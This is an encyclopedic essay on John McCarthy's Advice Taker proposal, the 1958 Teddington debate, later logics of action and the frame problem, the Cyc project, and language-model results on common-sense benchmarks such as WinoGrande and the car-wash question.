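# McCarthy's Advice Taker and the problem of common-sense reasoning in AI

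## The Advice Taker proposal of 1958

The Advice Taker is a computer program that the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in 1958 and never built. A user would tell it facts about an everyday situation and give it a goal. The program would use formal logic to deduce what followed from this information, then act on its conclusions. McCarthy described the design in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which he presented at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. The Advice Taker was one of the first proposals to treat everyday reasoning as a central problem for artificial intelligence (AI).

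McCarthy started from the observation that computers of the time could solve some problems that many adults find hard, but could not do everyday reasoning that any adult can do, usually without noticing. The Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw proved theorems in symbolic logic, and Herbert Gelernter was working on a program for geometry. Yet no program could work out that a person who is at a desk at home, has a car and wants to be at the airport should begin by walking to the car.

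Common-sense reasoning draws heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it and often cannot fully state. McCarthy's approach depended on people being able to write down enough of this knowledge in a formal language for a machine to reason with it. Researchers pursued this approach for decades, through logics of action and through Cyc, an enormous hand-written collection of everyday facts. Large language models take a different approach. They are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually trained further to answer questions and do tasks. Whether they have solved McCarthy's problem depends on what exactly that problem was.

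### Telling a machine instead of programming it

The proposal uses some terms from logic. A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given. A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. For example, "at" is the predicate in at(car, home), which means "the car is at home". A rule of inference lets a reasoner derive a new statement from others. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets a reasoner derive "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

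McCarthy defined common sense in terms of this kind of deduction. A program has common sense if it deduces, unprompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and what it is told. The word "immediate" excludes long chains of argument, such as a mathematician's. McCarthy did not specify how wide the class must be, and the definition provides no test for whether a program has common sense.

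McCarthy's larger aim was a machine that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned, in a sense, by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position and by varying its play when it reached a position it had lost from before. But Samuel had anticipated those kinds of change. McCarthy thought no existing or proposed scheme could discover something as abstract as the principle of the opposition, a general idea about which side will have to give way.

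A fully general method of learning existed, in which a machine represents behaviours as computer programs, or as networks of artificial nerve cells, and tries them out. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones, and that a small change in behaviour, as a person would describe it, seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. R. M. Friedberg's work, in which a machine altered programs at random and tested the results, supports this objection. McCarthy (1986) recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that Friedberg's machine had learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

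McCarthy based the project on the principle that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". If no one can convey an idea to the machine in a simple form, the machine has little chance of finding that idea by itself. Early versions of the Advice Taker would therefore only take instruction, and learning from experience would come later. The instructor would need to know no more about the program's inner workings than a teacher needs to know about a pupil's brain.

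People instruct one another mostly in declarative sentences, which describe a situation, plus a few imperatives that state what they want. Programmers instruct machines almost entirely in imperatives. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out a ready-made procedure faster and needs no previous knowledge to do so. But a declarative sentence has logical consequences and can be combined with what the machine already knows. Its meaning also depends much less on the order in which sentences arrive, so the instructor can add afterthoughts, and less on the machine's current state. McCarthy later illustrated how much more general declaratives are. A procedure for making noise helps only with making noise, but the fact that colliding objects make a noise can also help someone avoid making one, explain one, or infer from silence that two cars did not collide.

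### The design

The Advice Taker, which McCarthy planned as a joint project with Marvin Minsky, would hold all its information as expressions. Each expression is either a single term or a sequence of other expressions, and the computer would store it as a list structure, a chain of linked items that may contain further chains. Some expressions are declarative sentences, while others name individuals, functions or programs.

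Certain expressions are also objects, meaning that the system has information about them that it could not deduce from the form of their names. In McCarthy's example, 3812 is not an object to most people, but 1776 is an object to most Americans because they remember it as the year of the Revolution. Every object has a property list, which records the system's specific information about it.

McCarthy called the component that performs deduction the immediate deduction routine. Given a list of premises, it writes down every conclusion that follows in one step. It would probably use a single rule of inference, modus ponens combined with the substitution of particular things for variables, so that the memory would not fill up with special cases of general statements. The routine works the same way whatever the subject of the premises.

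The program runs in a cycle, drawing conclusions and obeying any that are imperatives. An imperative may tell it to print a sentence, to move sentences from one list to another, or to start the deduce-and-obey routine again on new lists, so its conclusions can direct its later reasoning. This was the main departure from the Logic Theory Machine, which had its heuristics (rules of thumb for guiding a search) written into its code. McCarthy wanted to state the heuristics in the same language as the facts, so that a user could improve them by making statements to the program.

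The routine could not work on everything the system knew, because that would take too long. Other procedures had to choose the premises first, and McCarthy wrote that the intelligence of the Advice Taker, "if any", would lie in those procedures. Choosing the few facts relevant to a problem from everything a system knows is now called premise selection.

### The airport example

McCarthy worked through one case. The speaker, whom the notation calls "I", is sitting at a desk at home. The car is at home too, and the speaker wants to be at the airport. These are the main premises, under McCarthy's own numbers:

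| No. | Premise | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I, desk) | The speaker is at the desk |
| 2 | at(desk, home) | The desk is at home |
| 3 | at(car, home) | The car is at home |
| 4 | at(home, county) | Home is in the county |
| 5 | at(airport, county) | The airport is in the county |
| 6 | at(x,y), at(y,z) → at(x,z) | "At" is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z |
| 8 | at(I,y), at(y,x), at(z,x), walkable(x) → can(go(y,z,walking)) | Within a walkable area, the speaker can walk from where he is to any other place |
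| 10 | walkable(home) | Home is walkable |
| 11 | drivable(county) | The county is drivable |
| 12 | did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y) | Having gone from x to y, the speaker is at y |
| 13 | want(at(I, airport)) | The speaker wants to be at the airport |

Premise 9 is the counterpart of premise 8 for driving, with the further conditions that the car is at the starting point and the speaker is at the car. (The number 7 belongs to an alternative way of stating transitivity.)

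The first deductions establish what the speaker can do. When x is home, y is the desk and z is the car in premise 8, the stored facts satisfy every condition except the speaker's position. This leaves at(I,desk) → can(go(desk,car,walking)), which means that if the speaker is at the desk, he can walk to the car. In the same way, premise 9 implies that a speaker who is at the car can drive from home to the airport. By premise 12, the speaker is at the car after the walk and at the airport after the drive.

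Three general premises about action turn these pieces into a plan. They use a predicate with the ungainly name canachult, apparently short for "can achieve ultimately". The formula canachult(x,y,z) means that in a situation where x holds, someone can perform action y, and that doing so brings about z. Premise 14 derives such a statement from an action's being possible and its having a known result. The program applies it once to the walk and once to the drive. Premise 15 chains the two together, so that being at the desk, walking to the car and then driving leads to being at the airport. Premise 16 produces the action:

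x, canachult(x, prog(y,z), w), want(w) → do(y)

Here prog(y,z) means doing y and then z. If x holds, if this two-step plan leads from x to w, and if the speaker wants w, then the program is to do y. The speaker is at the desk and wants to be at the airport, so the program deduces do(go(desk,car,walking)). Deducing this imperative starts the action of walking to the car.

The system would have to deduce the drive in a later round, and the notation had a small gap there. Premise 16 covers plans of two steps, but a speaker already at the car has only one step left. McCarthy saw that the system needed a way to treat a single action as a one-step plan, but he had not yet worked out the details.

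### Where the premises were to come from

A programmer could easily rig a demonstration like this by storing the answer among the premises. McCarthy therefore required that every premise, apart from the goal and the speaker's present position, be one that a machine with a human ability to find its way around could already be expected to hold in memory. No premise could be so specific that storing it amounted to anticipating the problem.

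The program then has to find those premises. It begins with only the goal, want(at(I,airport)), on what McCarthy called the main list. An observation routine detects that the only statement there expresses a want. The program combines this observation with a short and almost permanent list of standing orders, which direct it to look at property lists, starting with the most specific. If the speaker has never had to get to the airport before, the program finds nothing under that exact goal. It then moves up to the general problem of wanting to be somewhere, want(at(I,x)), and finds the premises about transitivity, walking, driving and the results of going. Another rule there directs it to observe where the speaker is, which yields premise 1. One level higher, under wanting anything, it finds the three general premises about action.

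The program finds the facts about particular places through another search. It works upward through the property lists of the origin and the destination until both lead to the county, a region that contains both the speaker and the airport. That brings in the premise about driving, which requires the speaker to be at the car. Getting to the car is a smaller problem of the same kind, and repeating the search brings in the premise about walking.

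McCarthy acknowledged that much of this was provisional. He had not settled the contents of the standing orders, what the observation routine might report, or a notation for its reports. He did not fully explain how the deduction would proceed once the premises were assembled, and he hoped to formalise the heuristics in another paper before anyone began programming. The program would simply follow some of the filed rules and reason about others as premises, and McCarthy conjectured that unconscious and conscious thought in humans might divide in the same way. If so, even knowledge that people never put into words could be filed as a rule.

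### The discussion at Teddington

The Mechanisation of Thought Processes symposium ran from 24 to 27 November 1958, according to the Science Museum Group's record of the proceedings. Some reprints misdate it. A 1986 file of *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) gives December 1959, and a 1987 version gives December 1958. McCarthy spoke in the same session as Minsky. Elsewhere on the programme, Frank Rosenblatt presented the Perceptron, an early neural network.

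The sharpest response came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and philosopher of language. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. Bar-Hillel then went through the airport example.

Bar-Hillel first objected to the word "at". If it means being part of something or immediately next to it, the relation is not transitive, because a chain of neighbours would soon put everything next to everything else. McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. That relation is transitive, although a person at a desk is hardly a place within the desk. In any case, none of the deductions that lead from the premises to the walk uses transitivity. It matters only in the search for premises, when the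 program moves from desk to home to county.

Time was a more serious omission. Whether to walk to the car depends on when the speaker has to be at the airport, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes, but the example includes none of this. The formulas have no place for a time, so the fact at(car,home) is stored as simply true, although it stops being true as soon as the speaker drives off. When McCarthy later extended his notation to represent changing situations, he ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

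Bar-Hillel also denied that the conclusion followed "in any serious sense", since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The conclusion does follow logically, because premise 16 is a rule to begin any two-step plan that leads to something the speaker wants. His examples show that this is a bad rule, because it involves no comparison of alternatives or costs. If the memory also held a two-step plan involving a taxi, the program would deduce that it should begin that plan as well. McCarthy conceded as much in general terms, replying that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

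The objection that Bar-Hillel called decisive concerned premise selection, or how a machine that somehow had countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few its deduction needed. McCarthy had put off the full answer to another paper, which Bar-Hillel thought quite right for a half-baked idea. Bar-Hillel said that people often fail to find the relevant premises, and he did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. In McCarthy's reprint of the exchange, Bar-Hillel puts the difficulty at 10^10 orders of magnitude above that of finding heuristics for proofs in elementary logic, a figure he can hardly have meant literally.

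Oliver Selfridge, whose own paper at the symposium described a learning system named Pandemonium, criticised McCarthy from the opposite side to Bar-Hillel, who wanted sound deduction from true premises. Selfridge said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and he regarded deductive logic as something that people put together from experience, with no special authority. He thought McCarthy was wrong to take logic for granted, because the machine would have to concoct it. For Selfridge, the proper test was whether McCarthy could change the program, bit by bit, until it did what he wanted. When Bar-Hillel protested that this was no defence of a system meant to reason faultlessly, Selfridge answered, "I am not defending his programme, I am only defending him."

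In his written reply, McCarthy took a different remark as Bar-Hillel's main point, namely that the premises could be assumed to be in memory. He explained that he had meant to rule out premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". With n known places in the county, there would be n(n−1)/2 such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places. Nobody remembers all of those, so it would be cheating to let the machine start with them. This is a good reason to store general rules instead of particular answers, but the reply does not explain how a machine finds the right rules among millions.

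McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a far more complex model. He wrote that the disagreement was over his contention that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small airport example, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. This was reasonable for some difficulties, such as the treatment of time and the choice between plans, which are both unsolved in the airport problem and can be studied there. It was much less convincing for premise selection, because a program can try all of the example's sixteen or so premises, and the trouble that worried Bar-Hillel begins only when there are too many to try.

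### What was built

McCarthy never wrote the program. He recalled in 1986 that the idea was well received but that very few people tried to carry it out in the following years. The main attempt was the 1964 Harvard dissertation of Fischer Black, later famous for the Black–Scholes formula in finance. Daniel Bobrow, in an MIT thesis of the same year excerpted on HOPL's *STUDENT* page, reported that Black's program could do all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems. He added that its deductive power was equivalent to that of the propositional calculus, the most elementary branch of logic, which cannot generalise about all things of a kind.

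At the end of the 1960s, Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute developed a stronger system called QA3. He described it in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* and named the Advice Taker as a forerunner. QA3 stored facts as axioms and treated each question as a theorem to prove. If it proved that a state could be reached, it could extract from the proof the actions that would lead there, much as in the airport example. It solved the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and a problem of McCarthy's about a monkey and some bananas. It also answered all twenty-three questions in a set from an earlier researcher, whose own program had failed on four of them. Answers took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

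QA3 had a form of automatic premise selection. It stored all its statements in one place and kept those in active use in another. A proof attempt started from the question alone, and the program brought in a stored statement only if that statement could be combined logically with one already in use. This worked, but on a small scale, because the computer typically had room for only a few hundred statements generated during a proof. Green had also taken the problems from collections of test questions and entered the facts for them by hand, so a person had already decided which facts were relevant.

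Green observed that the common-sense problems did not require difficult proofs by the standards of mathematical theorem-proving. This partly explains the oddity McCarthy began with. Once someone has written down the right facts, the reasoning that adults find trivial is fairly easy for a machine too, and most of the difficulty lies in supplying and retrieving the facts. QA3 also lacked the feature that gave the Advice Taker its name. Green wrote that harder problems might require the user to add "advice" about how to search, which would take a more flexible search strategy than the program had.

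Genesereth (1996), in *McCarthy's idea*, traced both logic programming and knowledge engineering to the Advice Taker proposal but judged that neither was true to its ideal. McCarthy spent most of the years after 1958 on what he regarded as preliminary projects, chiefly the programming language LISP. He explained that he had not attempted the Advice Taker mainly because he first wanted to learn how to express common-sense knowledge in logic, which he was still trying to do in 1986.

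## Two attempts to carry it out: logics of action and Cyc

Some researchers took up McCarthy's preliminary question of how to express common-sense knowledge in logic. They worked on examples as small as the trip to the airport and looked for a notation that yielded the right answers about actions and their effects. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought the notation was already good enough and the problem was that machines lacked the facts. In 1984 he began a project named Cyc to write them down.

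### Logics of action

The airport premises leave out time, and their rule for going somewhere gives only the speaker's new location. After the drive, at(I,desk) and at(car,home) are therefore still in memory. The program would still conclude that it should walk from the desk to the car, and it could not plan the drive home, because the only stored location for the car is the house.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, handled change by adding a situation to every changeable fact. A situation is the complete state of the world at one instant. In this notation, the situation calculus, at(car,home,S0) means that the car is at home in the starting situation, S0. The term result(a,s) stands for the situation that follows when someone does action a in situation s. The two steps of the trip then produce two new situations:

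S1 = result(walk(desk,car), S0)

S2 = result(drive(home,airport), S1)

An effect axiom describes what an action changes. A simple one for driving is:

at(I,car,s) ∧ at(car,x,s) → at(car,y,result(drive(x,y),s))

If the speaker is at the car and the car is at x, then the car is at y after a drive from x to y. Nobody has to cancel the car's old location, because a fact about situation S0 implies nothing about situation S2.

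Unfortunately, it implies nothing about S1 either. To work out the result of the drive, a program must know where the car is in S1, after the speaker has walked over to it. People take it for granted that walking to a car does not move it. In the situation calculus, someone has to write this down as a further axiom:

at(car,x,s) → at(car,x,result(walk(y,z),s))

This is a frame axiom, which states that one action leaves one fact unchanged. Walking also doesn't change the colour of the car or the price of petrol, so each of those facts needs its own frame axiom for walking, and another for every other action that leaves it unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean 100,000 axioms, less the few cases where the action does change the fact. The need for so many axioms is the frame problem.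 Using them is also laborious, because a program might have to carry each of the 1,000 facts forward ten times in a ten-step plan.

A natural remedy is one general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic has trouble with such a rule because adding premises never removes a conclusion. In default reasoning, new information can remove one. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then drops that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Around 1980, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others published logics that work this way. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes no exceptions beyond those the premises require. With it, a single axiom could replace the 100,000 by stating that whatever holds before an action also holds afterwards, unless the case is exceptional.

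Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (1987), in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection*, found a small example in which the rule fails, known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person who is alive at the start. Firing a loaded gun kills the victim. People expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the victim to die. This outcome involves one exception to the rule, because the victim stops being alive. In another outcome, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. This also involves one exception, because the gun stops being loaded. The logic provides no reason to prefer either outcome, so we can conclude only that one of them happens.

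One proposed repair was to prefer the outcome in which exceptions come as late as possible. It gives the right answer about the gun but fails on an example from Henry Kautz. A driver parks a car and returns hours later to find it gone, and the repaired rule implies that the car was stolen at the last possible moment.

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gave up the general default. For each changeable fact, he wrote one successor-state axiom, which covers everything that can make the fact true or false. For the car's location, the axiom is:

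at(car,y,result(a,s)) ↔ ∃x (a = drive(x,y)) ∨ [at(car,y,s) ∧ ¬∃x∃z (a = drive(x,z) ∧ z ≠ y)]

If action a is possible in s, the car is at y afterwards if and only if a was driving it to y, or it was already at y and a was not driving it somewhere else. Walking is not driving, so the car is still at home in S1. The drive puts it at the airport in S2, and the axiom also implies that it is no longer at home.

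The Yale problem also disappears. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loads it, or it was loaded before and the action neither fires nor unloads it. Waiting does neither, so a loaded gun stays loaded. Each fact needs one axiom, and each action needs one to define when it is possible, so the example of 100 actions and 1,000 facts needs about 1,100 axioms instead of 100,000.

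Reiter's axioms solved the frame problem in its original sense, which was how to write things down compactly, for actions whose effects someone can list in full. Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. The axiom for the car is false if tow trucks or thieves can also move it, unless someone adds them. It also leaves out indirect effects of driving, such as moving the suitcase in the boot. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name "frame problem" for something broader, how a thinker knows which of its many beliefs a new event bears on. That is close to premise selection, a problem Bar-Hillel had identified in 1958 and Reiter's axioms do not solve. With them, a program can work out what happens to any given fact, but if it has millions of facts, it still has to find the few that matter.

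### The plan for Cyc

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, took the opposite approach to the logicians. They wrote that AI had "for many years understood enough about representation and inference" to take on common sense, but that no one had done it. The project began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its immediate aim was to overcome the brittleness of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists and tend to fail on anything their builders did not foresee.

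Other researchers hoped that machines would pick up everyday knowledge by learning or reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explained why he had rejected this as a starting point. Learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", and reading requires the knowledge the machine is supposed to gain from it. McCarthy had similarly argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Lenat's solution was to write about a million axioms by hand. With those in place, the system would start to collect more knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success".

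Lenat supported the argument with pairs of sentences. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Likewise, "pen" means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing instrument in "The pen is in the box". Bar-Hillel had used a similar sentence about a box and a pen in 1960 to argue that fully automatic high-quality translation was impossible. Lenat claimed that statistics and word frequencies could not settle such questions, whereas a few facts about pens and police made them trivial. He seems to have meant counts of which words occur together, since he also gave the example of a typing error, "sock" for "dock", that such counts would miss because socks and toes often appear in the same sentence. As a claim about statistical methods in general, it was wrong,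 because large language models now handle such sentences.

The team originally planned to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia, beginning with about 400 articles chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each article, they would encode the stated facts and then the unstated ones the writer had assumed. The first article was on coke, the fuel, and understanding it turned out to require a good deal of economics. For example, a reader has to understand that people make coke from coal because the coke is worth more to them than the coal.

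McCarthy supplied another test: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. For a machine to infer this, the team had to spell out that people react only to events they know about, that news of famous people spreads, and that enemies take an interest in each other's deaths.

The remaining 99 percent of the encyclopedia was supposed to be much easier. A staff of ten to fifty people would copy the entry for a similar subject, such as pewter for Britannia metal, and edit the differences. In late 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. They said that if the rate did not level off, that would be an interesting finding about common sense. Lenat's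 1995 article gives no figure for this rate, although it would have been the project's best measure of how much tacit knowledge there is.

### How Cyc represents and uses knowledge

By 1995 the emphasis had moved from encyclopedia facts to the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. Lenat's examples of Cyc's assertions include these:

- Nobody can eat while asleep.
- A person's nose is normally visible to others, but the heart is not.
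- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The team first stored such knowledge in frames, which are records with a slot for each property of a thing. Frames were awkward for a statement like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what one country believes another wants. The team therefore moved Cyc to a language based on formal logic, with extensions that allow assertions about other assertions.

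Few everyday assertions are true in every situation. People can see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except in total darkness or during surgery. Cyc therefore places each assertion in one or more contexts, or microtheories, each with its own background assumptions. One context might assume healthy, sighted people and adequate light, and another might belong to a story in which vampires exist. When the system imports an assertion into another context, it must also import any of the original context's assumptions that the new one does not share.

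Within a context, most assertions are true only by default. The team at first attached numerical certainties to them, but dozens of people were making up values for hundreds of thousands of rules, and nobody could keep the numbers consistent. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against an answer and applies further rules to choose between them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc prefers the conclusion that Fred speaks Basque, because the argument about Vitoria is more specific. The Yale shooting problem lacked such a hand-written policy for settling conflicts between defaults.

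General rules reduced the number of assertions Cyc needed. Under a single rule, Cyc assumes that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Lenat and Marcus estimated that without this rule, Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million separate rules to cover the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. McCarthy had given Bar-Hillel the same reason for not storing a sentence about every pair of places in the county.

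Reasoning with so many assertions proved harder than storing them. A complete inference method can derive everything that follows from its premises, but general methods of proof are extremely slow in a language as expressive as Cyc's. The team gave up completeness and wrote specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. There were 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles transitive relations, such as location, by working out all the links in advance, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat's team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until about 2013, when they noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had run out of time. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

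McCarthy wanted one deduction routine that worked the same way on every subject, with the intelligence in the procedures that chose its premises. Experience with Cyc supports the second idea much better than the first. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a cumbersome route. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner. This made the search for relevant facts manageable one area at a time, but people also had to extract and write down the tacit knowledge of how to search.

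### Forecasts and results

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, put Cyc's eventual size at about 30 million assertions and its cost at $200 million. Both the essay and Lenat and Marcus's paper give a figure of 2,000 person-years. These figures can be compared with Lenat's forecasts, though the 1985 plan was measured in encyclopedia articles and the target of a million axioms comes from his recollection ten years later.

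| | Early plan | Position in 1995 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles, or a million axioms | About 1 million axioms | About 30 million assertions |
| Effort | About 150 person-years to enter the articles | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Learning by reading | From the mid-1990s | Approaching, with high hopes for the next ten years | People still checked each axiom by hand in 2023 |

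The team therefore reached a million axioms in roughly the time and with roughly the effort planned. But the forecast that a million axioms would enable the system to learn by reading was wrong, and even thirty million did not enable it to do so. Lenat pointed out that the number of assertions is a poor measure of progress, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones. The test he had set, whether the system could extend its own knowledge, was much better.

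Cyc did find uses. Prototypes in 1995 checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. Lenat's company, Cycorp, took over the project from the consortium and later worked for US military and intelligence agencies and businesses. In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc ready for general commercial use through another company, Lucid. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Lucid's work with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and the system would show the logical steps that led it to select each patient. The work required new medical knowledge and a new interface. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for chains of biological causes that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases.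 These chains often led to further predictions, such as a patient's vitamin D level, which researchers could check against the records.

It is hard to judge from such projects how much the common-sense core contributed, because firms that sell ordinary expert systems and database software do similar work, and Cycorp published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. In 2017 it also withdrew OpenCyc, a free version containing part of the knowledge base. Liu argued that the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse, and found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. This does not show that the knowledge base was useless, but after four decades it was Cycorp's responsibility to show that it was useful.

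The fullest defence of the project came from Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. They argued that a trustworthy system must be able to show its reasoning, and that Cyc can trace every step to the facts and rules behind it. In one worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step. From six everyday premises, among them that people love their children and smile when they are happy, a program can deduce that the person is probably smiling. They contrasted this with the ChatGPT of the time, which answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. The examples show how Cyc's explanations work but not how often Cyc is right, because the paper reports no test on questions that Cycorp had not chosen.

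Lenat and Marcus also conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that Cyc was often too slow, and that it understood English less well than ChatGPT did. They proposed combining the two kinds of system. Cyc would check a language model's claims and generate millions of obvious truths for its training that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model would translate English into Cyc's logical language. In an early trial, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produced a formula that looked almost right at first glance but wrongly represented a date as touching a blue object in Paris.

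This proposal reversed the order of the original plan. Lenat had expected hand-written common sense to make machine reading possible, but by 2023 he wanted to use systems that had learned language without such knowledge to help Cyc read. He died in August of that year, a month after the date on the paper. Cycorp continued to operate, and as of 2025 its income had come entirely from commercial work for about nine years.

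## How language models perform on common-sense tests

Language models learned much everyday knowledge from text, without the hand-written axioms that Lenat had thought machine reading would require. To meet McCarthy's definition of common sense, a model must also apply the right piece of that knowledge to a question nobody prepared it for. It must do so nearly every time if people are to depend on it. Most of the older tests measured only whether a model could choose the right answer from a short list.

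### Knowledge

Lenat's sentences about the police and the demonstrators form a Winograd schema, a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed using such schemas to test machine intelligence. They expected that a program would need to know something about the world to interpret the pronoun correctly in both sentences, because the sentences share almost all their words.

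At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. A language model they trained on it scored 90 percent on the original schemas and 79 percent on WinoGrande, where people scored 94 percent. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande. The same year, Davis, Morgenstern and others published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

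Critics raised two main objections to treating these scores as proof of common sense. One was that many questions contain shortcuts. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose the lions just because "lion" and "predator" often occur together. The other was that the schemas and their answers were on the web, so the models may have been trained on them. Both are good reasons to distrust a high score, but neither shows that a model lacks common-sense knowledge.

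Another way to judge a test is to see whether its scores predict anything else. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried this with 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used four common-sense benchmarks:

- WinoGrande.
- HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
- Social IQA, on people's motives and reactions.
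- Physical IQA, on the use of objects.

They then tested the same models on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, and used tests of grammar, science and mathematics to control for general ability.

The common-sense scores were most useful for predicting performance on two of the eight tasks, one about characters who hold false beliefs and one about tracking the physical state of objects through a series of events. They helped less with a task on what a sentence presupposes. For three tasks, the benefit depended on how the researchers measured performance, and for the last two, including one on sarcasm, the predictions were poor. The benchmarks were not best at predicting the tasks closest to their own subjects, so a high score on Social IQA is not good evidence of a separate social skill.

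Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. The paraphrased version of WinoGrande was a much worse predictor of performance on the false-belief task, with a rank correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and general ability, no correlation between a benchmark and a task remained statistically significant, although 23 models are too few for a powerful test. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the study is better evidence about the benchmarks than about what the best current models know.

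More direct evidence comes from questions that a model gets wrong even though it can state the relevant fact. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best of 12 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, avoided it in 27.1 percent, and in another 44 percent it noticed the problem but went ahead with the task.

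When the researchers returned to cases of this last kind and removed the misleading task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. The models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so this result is less surprising than it sounds and tells us little about cases in which they never noticed it. The failure rates also don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their questions until a strong model failed them. But the results show that a model can have a piece of knowledge and not act on it.

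### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an answer that seems obvious.

The question closely resembles McCarthy's airport problem. Both involve a person, a car and a short journey, and the reasoning is easy for anyone who has the right facts. A program using the situation calculus could immediately rule out walking if it started with two premises: washing the car requires the car to be at the car wash, and walking leaves the car where it is. A language model has to find these premises itself. Bar-Hillel had complained that the airport example left out distances, but in this question the distance is the only number given, and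 it distracts from the relevant facts.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. On a single attempt, 11 chose driving and 42 chose walking, usually on the grounds that the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Wunderlich then ran each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

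Some of the explanations were odd. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly recommended driving on the first attempt, but the reason it gave was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it gave the same reason but recommended walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might have to drive the car into an automatic wash, then recommended walking.

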